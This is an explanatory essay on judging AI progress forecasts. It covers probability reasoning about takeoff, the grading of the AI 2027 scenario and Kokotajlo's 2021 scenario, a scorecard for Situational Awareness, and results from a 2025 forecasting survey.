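The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so it would take five independent results of this strength to raise the probability above 50%, and thirteen to raise it above 80%. Real results are far from independent, since a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on the next. Early failure would also have been weak evidence, lowering the probability only to 26%.

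The data favor takeoff only because "no takeoff" includes a stall in progress, which would have made the early data unlikely. The table lists a stall separately from a continuing trend.

| | Before the early data | Probability of the data | After the early data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 14% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Trend continues without takeoff | 56% | 0.6 | 63% |
| Trend continues, then takeoff | 30% | 0.6 | 34% |

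The stall loses most of its probability, and the other two possibilities gain it in proportion to the probabilities they already had. How much a person should raise those probabilities therefore depends on how likely they thought a stall was. Someone who began with 60% on a stall, 28% on a continuing trend and 12% on takeoff should double the last two, to 56% and 24%. They should still consider a continuing trend more than twice as likely as takeoff.

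The actual disagreement about takeoff looks much like this example. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a workshop with Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan. That essay predicts that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. The participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written by both groups, says that AI matching top humans at virtually everything will probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". Lifland also agreed with most of a sceptic's forecasts for the end of 2027 in a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the scenario's writers in February 2026, predicted that even at the end of that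 year it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

The blog Second Thoughts went further and wrote that the predictions of the explosive and slower views "do not diverge" until such an AI exists. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could distinguish the views before then, and the blog changed the wording to "do not diverge much". Lifland expects plenty of earlier evidence, but thinks people will need to interpret it carefully and may fail to change their minds because no single result is decisive.

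People on both sides have nevertheless drawn strong conclusions from the early data. In autumn 2025, the blog post *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress about a month behind the scenario and concluded that dismissing such scenarios "seems unwarranted", though it conceded that the early predictions were the easiest to check. Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027* by describing how well Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which contained no takeoff, had done. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that AI performance has risen smoothly with computing power and data over more than six orders of magnitude, and that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in sixty years of trying.

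But *AI 2027* also predicts smooth progress through 2026, so the sixty-year record of smooth progress is only weak evidence against it. The record is stronger evidence against forecasts that earlier, weaker AI would cause an explosion. It provides little evidence about a feedback loop that becomes strong only when AIs do most of the research, because no AI did so during those years.

### The probability of the whole story

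A scenario with a takeoff has three parts, and its probability is their product:

P(scenario) = P(trend) × P(break, given the trend) × P(aftermath, given the break)

Suppose the trend has an 80% chance of continuing until the predicted break. If it does, the break has a 25% chance of coming on time, and if that happens, the aftermath has a 20% chance of resembling the scenario's description. The whole scenario then has a 4% probability. If all the early predictions come true, the first probability rises to 100%, but the scenario's probability rises only to 5%, because grading the early years doesn't test the timing of the break or its aftermath.

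The trend's success can therefore multiply the scenario's probability by at most 1/P(trend), which is 1.25 here. This limit is higher for bolder trend forecasts. If informed people had given the trend a 10% chance, its success would make the scenario ten times as likely, but the break and the aftermath would be as uncertain as before. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as "really two stories", normal progress until early 2027 and then a massive discontinuity, and argued that the first does not imply the second. The same limit applies to the survey of forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which was meant to help track something like an "AI 2027 worldview" but covered only a year before the break.

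A forecaster who foresaw the trend unusually well may also have good judgment about the break, so early success could still raise the second factor a little. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how far the 2021 scenario should increase trust in his later work, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." In 2021, he had looked at the existing technology and asked what the obvious next step would be, and he felt lucky to have gotten the exact years right. Predicting a takeoff also requires estimating how strongly AI research will feed back on itself, a skill the 2021 scenario did not test. If the 2021 scenario's success raised the chance of a break from 25% to 30%, the probability of the whole scenario in the example would rise from 5% to 6%.

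Detailed stories make this multiplication easy to overlook. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could happen. Likewise, some kind of takeoff is much more likely than the particular one in *AI 2027*, and refuting a detail of that story does not refute the general claim.

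### Late takeoffs

If 2027 ends without a takeoff, forecasters who predicted one that year can say it is just late. The *AI 2027* team stretches the scenario's remaining dates according to the pace multiplier, which was about 0.65 for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* used that multiplier to move the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

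Revising the predicted date of a takeoff to fit new measurements is reasonable, but it still assumes that a takeoff will happen. If progress always ran at two-thirds of the expected speed, the team could keep postponing the predicted takeoff for years without questioning the feedback loop that is supposed to cause it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts in world politics often defended failed forecasts by saying, for example, that they were only wrong about the timing or had almost been right. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian within five years. They later pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Tetlock accepted that any of these defences could be valid, but he found that experts who relied on them heavily tended to stay as confident as before.

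A forecaster can allow for delay and still lose some confidence with each year that passes without takeoff. Someone who gives takeoff a 50% chance within ten years, spread evenly over the period, should give it a 33% chance in the remaining five years if it hasn't happened in the first five. A forecaster who moves the date back but keeps the probability at 50% is using the timing error as an excuse.

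### A single history

AI will have at most one first takeoff, so there is no set of similar events to check a forecaster's probabilities against. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can look at hundreds of days given a 30% chance of rain and count how often it rained. Sarma and colleagues list this as a basic obstacle to judging forecasts of AGI, since calculating anyone's calibration requires resolved forecasts and there are none. If takeoff came in 2028, a person who had given it a 90% chance would look better than one who had given it 20%, even if 20% was the best reading of the evidence at the time.

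A cautious forecaster can also look worse than a careless one for a long time. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. People who predict about 0% will have the better record until it happens, which takes fifty years on average. Even then, their squared-error scores will be only slightly worse. Over fifty years with one catastrophe, the total penalty is 0.98 for always predicting 2% and 1 for always predicting 0%.

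One could judge forecasters by their records on other questions instead. Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill with short, well-specified questions carries over to long and vague ones. Sempere suggests one reason is that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" helps in predicting the next year but may hurt in predicting the next twenty. AI researchers lack training in forecasting and superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whose view should count more. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

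Other researchers can at least check the reasoning behind a forecast without waiting for the outcome. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically reproduced the influential forecasting models or searched them for coding errors. Such checks are worth doing, because titotal's critique exposed a bug in the *AI 2027* timelines model that moved its median by nine months. They can show that a forecast doesn't follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true.

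### Tests that run out and evidence that stays private

A takeoff would speed up progress just as AI approached the top of many existing tests. Once every new model scores close to 100%, ordinary and explosive progress produce the same scores. Sarma and colleagues describe how quickly this happened to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, after which many leading models clustered in the high 80s. METR's time horizon measurements had a similar problem at the start of 2026. The longest measured 50% horizon was just under five hours, and METR would have needed new tasks to measure a 24-hour horizon accurately.

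A model can also score highly for reasons other than greater ability. For example, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Harder tests, questions that change every month and secret test sets all help, and Sarma and colleagues recommend combining them. But researchers have to put each new test on the same scale as the old ones. If progress seems to speed up when the tests change, they have to work out whether AI is improving faster or the scale is inaccurate.

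Both camps in Asterisk thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might saturate all the capability tests cited for the leading models of 2025, but they disagreed about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that excellent scores on software problems would show that AI can replace software engineers. *AI 2027* treats some of the same tests, particularly those built from research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. Even perfect scores would therefore not settle the main dispute.

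Companies have more direct evidence about how much AI speeds up their research, including records of code changes and how projects move from idea to result. Most of this evidence is private, and Sarma and colleagues note that much of what outsiders hear comes from researchers with an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. When METR assessed the speed-up at Anthropic in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

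Without such records, even a forecast's starting point can be uncertain. After publishing *AI 2027*, its writers lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping with research in April 2025, when the story begins. Lifland explained in the comments at Second Thoughts that this was the main reason their uplift prediction looked so far behind schedule, because they were comparing the later value with the original starting estimate. If a takeoff began inside a company, outsiders might learn of it only when the company released a product. Both camps in Asterisk consider rapid progress in secret dangerous and want companies to report their capability trends publicly.

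### The right event from the wrong cause

A forecast can be right about an event but wrong about its cause. In a 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that capable AI agents would arrive in 2025, but he has called his account of the cause "totally wrong". He told Collier that he had expected companies to produce agents by training language models to play games such as *Diplomacy*. Instead, companies trained models on specially built sets of problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

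An error of this kind often does little harm to a trend forecast, because the graph looks the same either way. The error matters much more for a takeoff forecast, because the cause determines what happens next. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubled in 2028. If AIs doing research were the cause, progress might keep accelerating. If companies had bought many more chips or found one very good training method, progress could settle at the new pace or fall back. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, mentioned a possible example in August 2026. A rumoured backlog of gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, could push progress above its trend that year without any feedback loop.

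The forecaster can reduce this problem by predicting the steps as well as the result. If AI-run research will cause the acceleration, the share of research done by AI should rise first, and companies that rely more on AI should speed up more. If these predictions fail, the forecaster should not get full credit for a correct date.

### Forecasts that change what happens

People act on forecasts. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, became a target for the semiconductor industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it. The forecast helped companies coordinate their plans, but its accuracy partly reflected their effort to meet it.

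According to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, about a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance mentioned in an interview that he had read the scenario. It could have persuaded investors and governments to race or to slow down, so the scenario itself may be part of the reason if AI arrives early or late.

A forecast probably has little effect on the trend it predicts, because companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and several planned to automate their own research whatever anyone predicted. An influential forecast is more likely to change a political decision, such as whether governments restrict the automation of AI research. That decision determines whether anyone can test the takeoff part of the forecast.

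### Forecasts that apply only at full speed

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast only what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary materials implied that its forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed none. They now think a full-speed forecast is more informative than one that also includes guesses about how likely each degree of slowdown is.

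A deliberate slowdown would leave the forecast untested. Sempere describes the general dilemma. If a forecast shows that a risk is high, people may act to reduce it and prevent the event. Forecasters can instead ask how likely the event would be if nobody acted, but that question can't be resolved once somebody does.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposed a general pause but proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait would interrupt the feedback loop at the point where, according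 to a takeoff forecast, it should speed up.

Slowdowns would also distort the record of the forecasts that remain testable, because governments and companies have the strongest reason to slow down when takeoff looks close. Suppose full-speed development would lead to takeoff in 30 of 100 possible worlds, and people slow down in 18 of those 30 but in only 7 of the other 70. Development then continues at full speed in 75 worlds, and takeoff happens in 12 of them, or 16%. A forecaster who correctly said that full speed would lead to takeoff in 30% of worlds would appear to have overstated the chance of takeoff by almost 90%.

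The word "if" is also ambiguous in this example. The 30% is the probability of takeoff if every world went at full speed, while the 16% is how often takeoff happens in worlds where nobody chooses to slow down. Those worlds are a biased sample, because reassuring evidence is one reason for not slowing down. For a fair test, a forecaster has to specify which of the two probabilities they are giving.

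It is also hard to say when the condition has failed. Safety reviews, export controls and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid all keep development below its technical maximum, so a forecaster could almost always claim that the condition was not met. It would be better to estimate beforehand how much delay each of these would cause. A single 90-day wait can explain why a predicted event came about three months late, but not two years late. According to the AI Futures Project, the training step added to its model in August 2026 also lets it predict the effects of policies that limit computing power. If it published a forecast that assumed such a policy, that forecast could still be tested if the policy came into force.

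### Scenarios as planning tools

Many people who write and use scenarios would answer that accuracy is not the main point. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI scenarios to the contingencies that defence planners study, such as a conflict over Taiwan. Planners look for situations that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation, and they start preparing without first agreeing on the probability. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observable events should prompt a review of plans, for example when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or when more than half of AI research is automated.

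Writing a scenario can also expose assumptions. Kokotajlo told Collier that people often talk past each other when they use terms such as "fast takeoff", and that comparing two concrete stories can show where they disagree. Writing a scenario can also raise questions that are worth asking whether or not the writer's answers turn out to be right. In 2021, Kokotajlo thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings and place in the world only because his story had reached the point where users would be asking chatbots about these things.

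This defence excuses a scenario's wrong details and its low overall probability, just as a fire drill can be useful even if no fire starts in the room where the drill begins. The defence does not excuse the probabilities and dates that the writers attach to the story, which are ordinary forecasts that readers use to decide how urgently to act. Supporters also cannot count the story's early successes as evidence for takeoff while treating its failures as illustration.

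Planners also can't avoid probabilities entirely, because they have to choose which situations are plausible enough to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues warn that preparing for a very early AGI takes money and attention from present problems and could lead to badly designed regulation. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance, so Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the outcome would differ under different policies. Sempere suspects that scenario planning could be worse than ordinary forecasting in one respect, because it may assume more strongly that planners know broadly how events will unfold and give them no way to notice that all their scenarios are wrong. Writers of a takeoff scenario could reduce that risk by stating, for each major assumption, which observation would make them abandon it and when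 they expect to know.

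## How have detailed AI scenarios been graded, and how did they do?

Kokotajlo's team judged that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*, and in August 2026 it raised the figure to 70–90%. An outside grader rated more than half of the checkable claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario fully correct. These figures depend a good deal on the grader's choices about which sentences to treat as predictions, what to compare them with, and how to average the results.

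### From a story to a number

A scenario is written as a story, so a grader first has to extract predictions from it, and different people extract different ones. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), the grader also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, search the text. The model listed 29 predictions, and the grader accepted 23 of them, including two the grader had overlooked.

The next step is to set resolution criteria. Scenario writers rarely do this in advance, so graders can disagree about what vague wording meant. *AI 2027* described companies "frequently" updating their models. Its writers counted this as correct because releases had become more frequent. One reader had taken it to mean retraining every day or week, and suggested a grade of B or B-minus.

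The grader then has to find the actual values. The 2021 scenario predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations. The grader first compared this with a model that had used 3.5×10²⁴, so the prediction looked about 14 times too high. A reader pointed out that Grok-2 had used 3×10²⁵, which reduced the error to less than a factor of two.

For a numerical prediction, the grader can now compute a pace multiplier. Suppose a scenario predicts that a quantity will grow from 10 to 80 in a year, but it only reaches 40. The quantity is at half the predicted level, but it has completed two of the three predicted doublings, so the multiplier is 0.67. Finally, the grader averages the multipliers and stretches the rest of the scenario's timeline accordingly.

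### The first year of AI 2027

In February 2026, the scenario's writers published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, with a spreadsheet of every numerical claim.

| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
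| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Computing power | Rapid growth, including much larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Uplift in AI software research | Rising from the start of the story | Multiplier of 0.17 |
| 80% coding time horizon | An accelerating curve | Multiplier of 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the curve |

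The SWE-bench forecast was clearly wrong, with a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey made a similar mistake in their forecasts for the end of the year.

The team averaged the multipliers within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on whether it used means or medians. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so that category had more weight when each prediction counted equally. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The team preferred the lower figures, which made the scenario look worse. It argued, sensibly, that the main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce.

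The writers judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. As predicted, consumer agents struggled to find users in 2025 while coding agents spread quickly. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agreed, citing the poor results of a shopping feature that OpenAI tried with Walmart. Some of the other successes took little foresight. For example, the scenario's account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true at publication, as the team acknowledged. The team also admitted that it had overestimated the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months when the real lead was at most about two.

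### Two disputed entries

Time horizon has two grades because the writers had published a faulty graph. Their April 2025 model produced many simulated histories. For the grading, they took those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and used a central one. The measured 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of that history's curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph. The higher figure is a fair grade for the model, but readers in 2025 saw that graph, whose curve rose about one and a half times as fast as the measured horizon.

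Even the favourable grade covered only the early part of the curve, and an accelerating curve can look accurate for a year because it has not yet accelerated much. To stay on the corrected trajectory, the 80% horizon has to reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had forecast six hours for that date, and in October he wrote in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that this seemed on track. Six hours would be a twentieth of what the trajectory requires, though the true gap could be smaller because METR's tasks are a poor measure of very long horizons.

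The uplift entry is harder to interpret. Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and argued that the 65% average mostly reflected things less closely related to real-world capability, such as test scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that, apart from the team's mistaken starting estimate, uplift had grown at roughly the expected rate. A made-up example shows how this can produce a multiplier of 0.17. Suppose the team expected uplift to rise from 1.30 to 1.60, but it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift grew by the predicted 0.30, but measured from the assumed starting point of 1.30, it rose by only 0.05, about 0.17 of the predicted increase.

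In a comment, the AI Futures Project called the resulting grade "arguably" too harsh. It is too harsh as a measure of speed, but the low starting point is a real error in a forecast of takeoff, because the strength of the feedback depends on how much AI helps now.

### The August 2026 regrading

By August, revenue had exceeded the scenario's prediction. Valuation had grown at 44% of the predicted speed in the first grading, but Lifland judged that it had roughly caught up by spring. He relied on private share trading that valued the largest companies at around $1 trillion, the scenario's figure for April. OpenAI's official valuation was lower, at $852 billion.

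The AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65% because the team changed what it graded. It dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench, and its late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing power for lack of data, and graded public and internal uplift separately. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a track record should include them.

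The largest numerical error concerned public salience, meaning how much the public thinks about AI. The survey the team had chosen showed no increase. The team wondered whether it had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. It may be right, but replacing only the measures that give bad results will inflate the average score.

In the chapter on mid-2026, China also "wakes up", and the Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring chips a priority. The team saw no sign that this had happened. It had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, but judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was. The chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, was much more accurate, as was the estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind (the measured gap was about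 seven).

Forecasters who grade themselves have a stake in the result, and they choose the measures. The bias seems limited in this case because the team published its workings, used the less flattering average in February and graded uplift against its original estimate.

### A scenario faster than its writers expected

The multiplier can be below 1 even when progress is as fast as the writers expected, because 2027 was only their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and their medians were later. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but Lifland's median was 2030. Arrival in mid-2030 would take about 63 months, which is 0.37 times the scenario's pace. The actual pace of 0.65 was therefore slower than the scenario's but well above the pace implied by Lifland's median.

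Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a reason to expect scenarios of this kind to place events too early. The writers repeatedly ask what is most likely to happen next, but a step can take far longer than its most likely duration and only a little less, so its average duration is longer. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each most likely to take one month but taking a month and a half on average. The scenario would last ten months and the real events would last fifteen on average, giving a multiplier of about 0.67 even if the writer had judged every step correctly.

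This makes the scenario a poor guide to what its writers believe. If supporters credit the writers for each early success and excuse each delay by pointing to the later medians, no result can count against them. Scoring the medians themselves and comparing the scenario with a rival would be fairer. One commenter wished someone had written a much slower scenario with predictions for the same tests. Without one, it is hard to say whether a multiplier of 0.65 is good.

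### Stretching the rest of the story

To redate the takeoff, the team divided the time between the start of the story and each later event by the measured pace:

new date = start + (old date − start) / pace

The story starts in April 2025, and its takeoff runs from January to December 2027, or from month 21 to month 33. At a pace of 0.65, those become months 32 and 51, which are December 2027 and June 2029. The published averages give quite different dates:

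| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (lowest category average) | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 (team's summary figure) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 (mean of individual predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of individual predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The calculation also lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to about 18, at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, but none of the 2025 data supports that. The multiplier came from revenue, valuations, test scores and computing power at a time when AI was giving researchers modest help. In the scenario, the speed of events in 2027 depends on how well AIs do research and how quickly further progress gets harder. A company could earn money more slowly than predicted and still have a fast takeoff, or the reverse.

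The forecasters gave the method little weight. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the length of takeoff was about one year and Lifland's was about two, regardless of what the rescaled story implied. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than the forecasters had thought. In August, a pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier by one month in response.

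Three months later, by contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI, which they calculated was five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the probability of at least a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

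At the 75% pace from August, November 2026 should have looked like June 2026 in the story. On this measure, it looked like April 2027, so the multiplier was off by ten months on the quantity that matters most for takeoff. This measure replaced the entry that got the worst grade in February.

The November result is uncertain because it concerns one company and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, with AI's share at about 1.2, which would probably erase the lead over the scenario. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that events were now well ahead of the original story but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and his colleagues all considered it likely.

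### Outside grades of AI 2027

The verdict on a scenario can depend on whether graders measure the delay or the rate of progress. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* put progress about a month behind the scenario. Commenters pointed out that the scenario was only about five months old, so a one-month delay meant progress was about 20% slower than predicted. One of them calculated that the SWE-bench score had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three, which is a third slower.

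They also disagreed about the scores. The post listed Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 at 82% on SWE-bench, which came from running many attempts in parallel and selecting among them. The scenario had predicted 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but the post used scores from that test's successor, OSWorld-Verified. One model scored eight points higher on the new test than on the old one and another scored seven points lower, so it was unclear whether the substitution had raised or lowered the grade.

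By spring 2026, an independent tracker had sorted 53 of the scenario's claims by status: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. Its headline figure was that 27 of the 53, or 51%, were at least on track. That share rises to 61% if the untestable claims are excluded, and to 87% if the emerging ones are excluded too. According to the tracker, predictions about security and governance had tended to come true early, while those about capabilities ran late. Its main example was Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before a fictional model does so in the story.

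Todd considered the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. The revenue comparison is useful independent support, but for the overall pace Todd relied on the scenario team's own figure of 70% to 90%.

Naam gave the harshest grade, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google published data on how often their AIs succeed at real tasks inside the companies. The AIs succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam corrected for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The original scenario overestimated these task lengths by more than a hundredfold, and the gap widened between June and October.

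The prediction was about tasks like those in METR's tests, so this does not refute it. The writers had warned that real work could be much harder for AI, and experts do familiar work faster than the programmers whose times METR uses. But the scenario depends on AIs that can carry out long research projects in a real company. If AIs with a long horizon on test tasks have a horizon of minutes on real ones, a good grade on this entry is weak evidence that such AIs are near.

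### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario has a longer record. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* covers its claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's own totals for the last two columns are each one too low.) The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for the first year to 44% for the third. A decline is expected when each year of a scenario builds on the one before.

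The grader also scored difficulty, from 1 for something widely known to 5 for a prediction with no trend behind it. Multiplying correctness by difficulty partly corrects for easy predictions by giving them little credit. The predictions that most impressed the grader included the size of the largest training run in 2024 and the claim that AI companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. Two of the worst were that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 and that new factories would end the chip shortage. The scenario's claims about technology did better than its claims about society, and its predictions of what AI would be able to do tended to be too low.

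The predictions averaged 1.43 on a correctness scale from 0 to 2. Isaac Asimov's predictions had averaged 0.82 under the same scheme, but the grader called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

The difficulty scores also depend on whose knowledge the grader uses as the baseline. Kokotajlo remembers that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 thought the scenario was about right. A claim that looked prescient to the public may therefore have been a common opinion among a few hundred specialists. Choosing to listen to those specialists still showed good judgment, but that is a different skill from forecasting better than they did.

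Besides his mistake about how companies would train agents, Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared and that he overemphasized video games as products. Scott Alexander wrote at Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take the scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander was introducing a sequel he had helped write, so the hour-long outside grading deserves more weight, even though it is rough.

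### Situational Awareness

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. A public scorecard graded eight of its main claims in mid-2026. Three were on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, the growth of effective compute, and investment, which had exceeded the prediction. Two were still open: AIs that do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and a formal US government project to build AGI. The intelligence explosion and superintelligence were too far off to grade. As with *AI 2027*, the successes were all in the part of the forecast that dealt with trends.

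The scorecard marked one claim wrong, that open-source AI would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. By its estimate, the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. A commenter objected that the Chinese models were still behind, and that investors evidently believed in the leading companies' advantage. The grader had deliberately interpreted the claim as a careful reader of the essay would have in 2024, which made it broader than a prediction that the very best models would stay closed. Unlike most other graders, this one had also stated in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

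Graders again choose how many claims to count. The AI Prophecy Index, an online ledger of AI forecasts, tracks 22 predictions by Aschenbrenner. The graders are also less independent of one another than they appear. Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis for a separate evaluation in March 2026. The mid-2026 scorecard used Claude to gather evidence and took one of its revenue figures from the March evaluation.

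That evaluation called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest available figure was $60 billion. A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially before April. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction therefore came true almost exactly on time if the companies' revenues can be combined, but if one company has to earn it all, even Anthropic was about a third short in September.

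## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress one to four years ahead?

Forecasters looking one to four years ahead have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Their forecasts of several test scores for 2025 were close, but they underestimated revenue by almost half, and a large survey of AI researchers was off by decades on mathematics. Surveys and tournaments provide a more reliable record than graded scenarios because the organisers usually set the questions and resolution criteria beforehand, and many people answer the same questions.

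### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, and Epoch AI later analysed the answers. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% thought this would happen by 2040.

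| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
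| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate only because it combined forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median of the later ones was about 10 points too high.

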